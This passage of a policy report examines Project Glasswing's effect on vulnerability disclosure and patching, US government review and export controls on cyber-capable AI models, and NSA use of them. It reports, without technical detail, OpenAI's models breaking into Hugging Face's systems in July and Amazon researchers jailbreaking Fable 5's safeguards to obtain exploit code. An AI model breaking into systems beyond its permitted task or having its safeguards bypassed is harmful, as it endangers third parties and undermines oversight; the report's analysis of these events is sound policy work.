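Over the longer period that Mosk used to count attacks, the Glasswing firms published about 340 flaws a month before the launch, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9%. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1% even though attacks haven't fallen. Mosk accepts this explanation for the drop in the share, which he calls only suggestive because, with just 13 Glasswing firms, his estimates may look more precise than they are. Exploited flaws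 are so rare that his data rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms' products but not a moderate rise or fall.

Despite this result, early access may have a benefit that has not appeared yet. Before Glasswing began, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so early access could not have stopped many of them. Defenders fixed flaws that attackers had not found with their existing tools but might have found in 2027 with better models. The fixes are worth more the sooner attackers catch up with defenders.

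Disclosure can also help attackers. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers did not use the extra exploits, perhaps because they already had more than enough. AI could change that by reducing the work each attack takes. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

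### Did the fixes reach anyone?

Mosk measured how quickly software makers fixed reported flaws and how quickly the organizations that package Linux for users passed on fixes. The data on software makers came from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' findings to them and records the dates of each report and fix. The Glasswing firms did not slow down relative to other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Before the launch, they had fixed only 28% of the flaws reported through the program within 90 days. The Linux organizations passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

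Both measures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, and neither tracks whether the hospital installs the patch. Mosk acknowledges that his results concern how software makers repair their products, not the security of software in use. This is the study's most important limit. A hospital that receives twice as many patches but installs them at the same rate as before could have more publicly known flaws in its systems.

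Some indirect evidence about this last step comes from the policy group Aspen Digital, which reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. Attackers are known to use these flaws, so organizations have strong reason to fix them quickly. The slowdown may be unrelated to Glasswing, but it suggests that many organizations were already struggling to keep up when the number of patches jumped.

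### What happened to independent researchers?

Mosk followed 7,237 researchers from outside the Glasswing firms, each credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so the model seems to have led them to switch to other firms' code rather than stop looking for flaws.

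For most of these people the change was small. Researchers who had done more than half of their work on Glasswing code were credited with about one fewer flaw there every two years. Their advantage was already shrinking before the launch, so Glasswing may not have caused the whole decline.

The 57% figure is consistent with the tripling of outside reports to the same firms because flaws credited only to people with no record in 2024 quadrupled. These more than replaced the flaws that established researchers no longer reported. The established researchers' move helped other software makers, who got experienced researchers' attention at no extra cost.

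Mosk could not measure what the researchers earned. The Atlantic Council reports that bounty programs are struggling to handle the number of findings and that rewards for outsiders are lagging. The curl project ended its paid bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If other projects do the same, more researchers may leave than Mosk's findings for the first six months suggest.

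### What did the participants count?

The best-known figures about Glasswing come from the participants, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Who counted | Were the flaws fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month | About 50 partners, with only the total published by Anthropic | Most were not yet public |
| 2,000 bugs at the network company Cloudflare, 400 of them high or critical | Cloudflare, as reported by Anthropic | Not stated |
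| 271 flaws in Firefox 150 | Mozilla | Yes |
| More than 2,100 flaws in customers' own code in three weeks | Anthropic, from customers' use of Claude Security | Yes |

Mozilla's figure is the most informative about Mythos Preview because it counts repairs in a named product. Anthropic says the number is more than ten times what Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Nobody outside the program can check the 10,000 findings or their severity, so that total is the least informative, but it is still a rough guide to the backlog. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 firms, so the partners were finding flaws far faster than they were publishing them.

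By late May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings in Anthropic's search of open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were high or critical. If the partners' count of 10,000 includes unreviewed findings, it could fall by a similar proportion after review.

### The repair backlog

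Anthropic said in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on how quickly they could find them. Some maintainers of open-source projects had asked it to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so that average probably reflects the flaws that were easier to patch.

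The backlog then grew. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, covering findings of every severity by all its models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Roughly 28,000 suspected flaws had not been checked by outsiders or reported to a maintainer. If maintainers continued to patch about 90 a month, their average since April, they would need about four years to deal with the reports they already have. The work may take less time, because some reports will need no fix and Anthropic probably misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

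VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes. That figure covers entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of findings. It is fair grounds for criticizing Anthropic's record-keeping, but it is almost certainly too low to be a good measure of Glasswing. VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, more than twice as many. Neither total includes what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repaired in their own products, as the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

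VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited just two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers exploit only about 1% of all published flaws within a few months, so we would expect around four here, and the difference between two and four is too small to be much evidence of exaggeration.

VulnCheck's point about duplicates is stronger. It had warned that other people would find many of the flaws during the wait, and the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in early November. Anthropic updates the list in large batches, which may explain why the jump was so sudden. Duplicates matter because criminals can also find the flaws that other honest researchers can find.

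The experience of curl, the data-transfer program, helps explain why Anthropic and its critics describe the same reports so differently. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se, that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 91% of the reports described a real problem, close to the 94% that Anthropic's reviewers confirm, but only 11% described a vulnerability by the project's own standards. The project had recently made those standards stricter, and Anthropic itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

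The same service also found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. The discovery showed that there was more to find in curl after Mythos Preview examined it in the spring, when it found only one minor flaw and it seemed possible that little was left. The maintainers can't know in advance which of the many reports they receive is the serious one.

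Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that the problem now is "high volume, high quality". Other projects are under similar pressure. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. AI has not taken on enough of the repair work to offset the increase. Some of the patches that came with curl's 45 reports were almost right, but people more often had to write the fix themselves.

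The overload has already weakened one protection. Curl's main maintainers were close to exhaustion, so since October 26 the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws before users get a fix.

Companies and governments have started to pay for repair as well as discovery. At least five industry projects for fixing open-source software appeared within about two months in mid-2026, and the US government announced a clearinghouse for reports. One of the five, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, rewrites fixes for the older versions that companies run, so that they can patch without a risky upgrade. Its customers get these fixes first, while everyone else has to wait for the public release.

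### Should more defenders have had the model?

Mosk's results support giving a powerful model first to organizations that can repair their own software. The Glasswing firms disclosed far more flaws and did not become slower at fixing the flaws others reported. But he compared firms with access to firms without it, and no study has compared a narrow release with a wide one.

Some of the evidence favors wider access. Claude Security's customers patched their 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a public model that was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says they were fast because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Restrictions can also hinder defenders responding to an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating, and it had to use a Chinese open-weight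 model instead.

Aspen Digital therefore argues that the US government should help operators of critical infrastructure get capable models instead of concentrating on restrictions. It adds that the operators also need people who can check what the models find. Otherwise they will get long lists of suspected flaws and no way to tell which ones matter.

The case for wide access is much weaker when people use the model to find flaws in software that someone else has to fix. Each additional user sends reports to the same few maintainers, and duplicate reports of a known flaw don't make anyone safer. Since August, Anthropic has given customers Mythos 5's findings but not the model itself. This reduces the risk of misuse, but it helps maintainers only if the findings come with working patches.

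Google and Microsoft had time to start securing their own code in the two months before Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. Two months was far too short for volunteer projects, which had not yet received reports of most of the flaws the model had found.

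## How does the US government control the release of cyber-capable models?

No US law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But since June 2026, the Trump administration has influenced when the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached the public and who could use them first. It has used a voluntary review program, private requests and, in one case, export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The terms of the review program were still secret in October, and Congress has not passed a law to replace it.

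### From deregulation to testing

Donald Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and repealed it after taking office. The order contained only two main kinds of rules for AI and cloud companies. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that both were small compared with what the Trump administration has since built.

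Mythos Preview changed the administration's approach. After Anthropic announced the model in April, officials warned the heads of large banks about AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic says it worked closely with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the White House's cyber and science offices and the national security agencies as they developed the approach set out in the June executive order. Anthropic was also the first company affected by the new policy.

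On May 5 the government's testing body, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. They give officials an early look at new models, but the announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

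### What Executive Order 14409 provides

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have, so it can't create new duties for private companies by itself. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure with the developers, which works like this:

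1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold that the agencies set.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
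3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. The order sets no time limit for the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month. It also has no provision for a model that officials conclude is too dangerous to release.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for foreign governments to learn which abilities worry the NSA, and harder for a developer to tune a model to score just under the threshold. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats all companies alike. The work of CAISI, which NIST has since renamed, is more open. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's role as leading unclassified evaluations under voluntary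 agreements.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the review program authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may do under that section and leaves their powers under other laws, including export law, unchanged. A developer also can't sue to enforce the 30-day limit, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

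The order also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, find and confirm flaws, and prioritize repairs and patches. This coordination could reduce the duplicate reports that have swamped open-source maintainers, but it doesn't add people to write patches. CISA also has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order provides no new money for this and only directs the budget office to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for finding flaws.

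### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members on June 9, one week after Trump signed the order. Before the launch, US officials, the UK's AISI, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks.

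Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a narrower method, wording their requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis of what followed, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites press reports that a US company had taken its concerns to senior officials.

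At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately required Anthropic to have a license before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

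Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that if recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, no developer could release new models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of June, reports tests of other models on the same material. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the same exploit demonstration.

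If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 did not deny attackers anything in Amazon's report. But the tests don't fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, so a way past them might have done more damage on harder targets than the ones Amazon chose. Anthropic replies that the method unlocked only tasks it blocks as a precaution, not the dangerous ones. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

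The government restored access in stages. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. These partners were US organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model too. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the more dangerous model, because the government knew who would be using it. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after access had ended. Most of Glasswing's other members, including the foreign ones, had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

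### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter.

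Anthropic also published its own commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with testing. It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, take part in the clearinghouse, and set aside computing power for government research.

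Ordinary users also faced some disruption. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming.

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability. The government might still have disputed the score, but both sides could have examined the evidence for it. Anthropic is not neutral, because the scale will be used to judge its own products.

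### The legal basis for the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter. Export rules usually apply to everyone who handles a listed item, but the department uses this kind of letter to tell one company that it now needs a license for particular transactions. This lets officials act within hours and against a single product, without writing a general rule first.

Export law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without permanent US residence, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under this principle, an export rule could stop Anthropic's foreign employees from using a model in their office in the United States.

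The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that allows license requirements when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identifies several weaknesses in this reasoning. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Fable 5's customers use the model remotely and never receive its weights, and the department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks that power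 now. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including citizens of close allies.

The department's worry about foreign spies was still reasonable. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave it a factual basis. Legally, though, a concern about China and Russia doesn't obviously justify cutting off a user in Canada.

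Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees there, sued to have the letter struck down, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers. Since the department has withdrawn the controls, the courts may never decide the question. If they don't, the department could use the same argument against another company, which would be as unsure as Anthropic was whether the order was lawful.

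### GPT-5.6 and the request to wait

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. At the government's request, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The analysis firm Stratfor notes that OpenAI said publicly it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

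OpenAI agreed to the government's request without a legal order. But it did so two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products overnight, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. The executive order had told agencies to design a framework for such reviews, but the framework didn't exist yet, so OpenAI and the officials were improvising a procedure.

The delay probably did little for defenders. If they have a 63% chance of finding a given flaw within a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, a 12-day head start lets them find about 3% of existing flaws. The full 30 days would let them find about 8%, and only if they started searching on the first day. The stronger reason for a short delay is to test the model's safeguards before criminals can, and that testing takes days or weeks.

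### The unpublished framework

The 60-day deadline in the executive order fell on August 1. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. By September 10, the administration had not published the framework. Participating companies did not have to publish the results of a review or disclose that they had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

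Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from three sources who spoke to Axios. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a second-hand account of that reporting, says the framework covers closed models with abilities that could threaten national security and exempts open-source models. Officials examine the covered models in secure environments, while the developer limits its own employees' use of them for 30 days.

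The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds alone, because a review before release matters most for open-weight models, which their developers can't withdraw afterward. It does have practical reasons, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their developers have little reason to submit them to the NSA. But the exemption still leaves a gap, and Isaac Harris, who heads the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that it was unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards in the US market.

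OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for hacking, went through the review before its release in September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reported that Altman stressed that taking part was not mandatory and added, "But we of course did it." He called the review productive. Neither side has published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for changes or approved the model without any.

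The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK, whose AISI also tests American models before release.

### Is this a licensing system?

Conner argues that the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The program is voluntary in name only, because the export order against Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer.

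Some free-market critics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeats an argument made when Trump signed the order, that it would create an involuntary approval system in practice, and presents the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases as proof. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute suspected that the priority had become "taking down Anthropic", which was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation also complained that his case-by-case crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026).

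The administration has defended itself mostly in short statements. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A former official said Trump is friendly to business up to a point but will force a company to fix a problem if it is slow to do so. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

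The administration has a better argument than the one its officials have made. Models with serious hacking ability arrived within months, Congress had passed no law about them, and export controls were one of the few tools that could stop a release immediately. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks and ended with a stronger filter and closer cooperation. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

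Whether the system amounts to licensing depends mainly on whether a company can refuse, and no company has clearly tested this. OpenAI agreed to wait, and Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 before launch, so the Commerce Department was not punishing it for avoiding review. This weakens Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies for not complying. But OpenAI evidently waited for approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, and after the Anthropic case, a developer would take a large risk by releasing a model without approval. Review is therefore now close to compulsory for the few companies with models at this level.

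The current system is in some ways worse for developers than ordinary licensing, because they can't read the standard, get a decision with reasons, or appeal to a court, as license applicants usually can. The public is worse off too, because it can't tell a decision based on security from a political favor. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and keeps the other party out. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret rules might hide it if it had.

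Other critics think the order is too weak. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the plan to measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and calls it a sturdier basis for review than Biden's order. But it objects that section 3(c) rules out the mandatory system that such a benchmark would make workable. This criticism is compatible with Conner's, because officials have a great deal of power over companies that want to stay on good terms with them but, apart from a contested use of export law, no clear authority over a company that doesn't.

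Anthropic has asked for a statute. On the day of the shutdown, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Large developers may also have a commercial motive for supporting such rules, which would benefit them if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a further agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but adds no legal duties. Trump has described his approach as encouraging "self-policing".

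The first deadlines came out of a meeting on December 3, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, and the companies will aim to have a board committee check compliance by then. The accord deals with how developers run their businesses but doesn't settle who decides whether a model may be released.

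### The bills before Congress

Three bills would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
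|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Stage | Revised version of an earlier bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding safety standards and power to block release |

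Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, writes that the original FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have overridden some state laws. The new version would not override them, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate proposal with sponsors from both parties, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a temporary slowdown or shutdown of a model that threatens catastrophic harm.

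Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act a formal version of what the administration already does. The two share the basic idea of approval before release, but the Act would put the requirement in public law. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which could include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities.

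Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain while Trump can veto it. He has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a bill would need many more Republican supporters than the SAFE AI Act, which now has one.

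If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months later. In that time, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete would double nearly four times at the pace AISI estimated in February.

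## What do US intelligence and military agencies want from the developers?

The agencies that review the strongest models also want to use them. The NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also wants to hear of the most dangerous discoveries first and influence who else learns of them. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, wants models it can use for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused those terms, and the Pentagon has declared the company a security risk, although the NSA seems to be a customer.

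### The NSA's use of Mythos

In April, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Axios also reported that British intelligence had access through AISI. Reuters could not immediately verify the NSA's use of the model, and neither Anthropic nor the agency replied to its questions, according to The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*. Anthropic has not named most of the organizations in Glasswing, so its public list does not show whether the NSA is using the model.

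On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on the record how quickly Mythos had worked against classified systems. Members of his committee receive secret briefings, so he was in a position to know. But security experts doubted his account, and no public test report exists to check it against.

Their caution seems right. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a model that took one over quickly had probably started inside it. In April, Mythos Preview usually failed to finish even AISI's small, undefended test network. Quick success on a classified network would have been a far greater achievement if the network was well defended, but not if it was a few neglected machines.

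The evidence of offensive use is weaker. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* repeats a report by TechTimes that about six Anthropic engineers are working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for its operations. Unnamed sources said the model could be used against networks in countries such as China and Iran. This is a thirdhand description of a possible use, and no official has confirmed it. Still, it would be surprising if a spy agency with such a model used it only for defense.

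### Report a flaw or keep it?

Suppose the NSA runs Mythos on the software of a common office router and finds a zero-day. A foreign ministry that it spies on may own that router, and so may an American hospital. If the agency tells the maker, both can become safer, but if it keeps quiet, both stay exposed. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in 2017. The process works roughly like this:

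1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet public, submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. It recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret.
2. Other agencies have five business days to respond if they have an interest. They include the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, the Treasury and Commerce.
3. If the agencies disagree, they try to reach a consensus. If they fail, a board of their representatives votes.
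4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The duty to submit a flaw begins when the government learns of it, so a flaw that only Anthropic knows about is outside the process. The charter doesn't require the company to report such a flaw to anyone. If the NSA finds a flaw by running Anthropic's model, the duty applies just as it would with any other tool.

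The rules are less clear for flaws that companies share with the government. The charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers and are meant to be disclosed quickly. Reports to the Treasury's new clearinghouse, which the NSA is helping to set up, might qualify for that exemption. But open-source maintainers could need years to work through their backlog, and it is not publicly settled whether the NSA may use a flaw from the clearinghouse before the flaw is patched. The charter also allows agreements with private partners to limit what the government discloses, so the terms of a contract with a developer could affect disclosure as much as the board's vote.

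The process was also built to handle small numbers of flaws. In its first public report, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but did not say how many it had kept secret. Anthropic alone has reported over a hundred times as many to open-source maintainers. Officials from a dozen agencies cannot debate thousands of flaws one at a time, so they would need a general rule, such as disclosing every flaw in widely used software unless an agency makes a specific case for keeping it secret.

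A yearly review may also be too slow. RAND found that other people rarely rediscovered a secret flaw within a year, but at the illustrative rate, searchers with strong AI would rediscover most of these flaws before the first review.

When companies know of thousands of unfixed software flaws, the government also loses control over some of its own secrets. Anthropic could report a flaw to the software's maker without knowing that the NSA had relied on that flaw for years. The NSA therefore has a reason to ask developers what they have found, and sometimes to ask them not to disclose it.

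### The weaknesses in encryption

A case of this kind became public in December, though it concerned mathematics rather than software. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies confirmed this in a joint statement published by OpenAI on December 5 and said they had promptly told the US government.

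Cryptography uses mathematics to scramble data and to prove who sent it. When a nurse's laptop connects to the hospital's server, the two have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might tap, and the laptop has to check that it has reached the right server. Both tasks usually rely on a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a common type, the server chooses a secret number k and publishes

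Q = k × G

where G is a publicly known point on a curve, and multiplying means adding the point to itself k times under the curve's own rules of addition. Computing Q takes a fraction of a second. On the popular curve P-256, the best published way to recover k from Q with an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps.

At a billion billion steps a second, an attack that needs 2^128 steps would take about 10 trillion years. A shortcut that reduced this to 2^110 steps would alarm mathematicians, but the attack would still take 40 million years. With a shortcut that needed only 2^80 steps, it would take two weeks. Either shortcut could be called a "weakness", and the companies have not said how large theirs are.

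They haven't named the affected systems either. The best clue is Google's announcement on December 3 that it would stop recognizing P-256 certificates in mid-March because of "increased urgency", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*. This suggests that elliptic curves are affected, but Google may just have been taking a precaution.

The government had issued its own warning on December 2, when the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. A large enough quantum computer would break elliptic curves, but the newer methods rely on problems that even a quantum computer should be unable to solve quickly. President Trump had already ordered a faster move in June, in Executive Order 14412, and an earlier NSA (2026) announcement had set out measures to implement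 the order. Those earlier steps were a response to quantum computers, which nobody has yet built on the necessary scale, but the companies' discoveries meant that the old methods might fail sooner.

The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director also said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar abilities eventually, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's NCSC, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. His confirmation matters because he works for neither the companies nor the US government.

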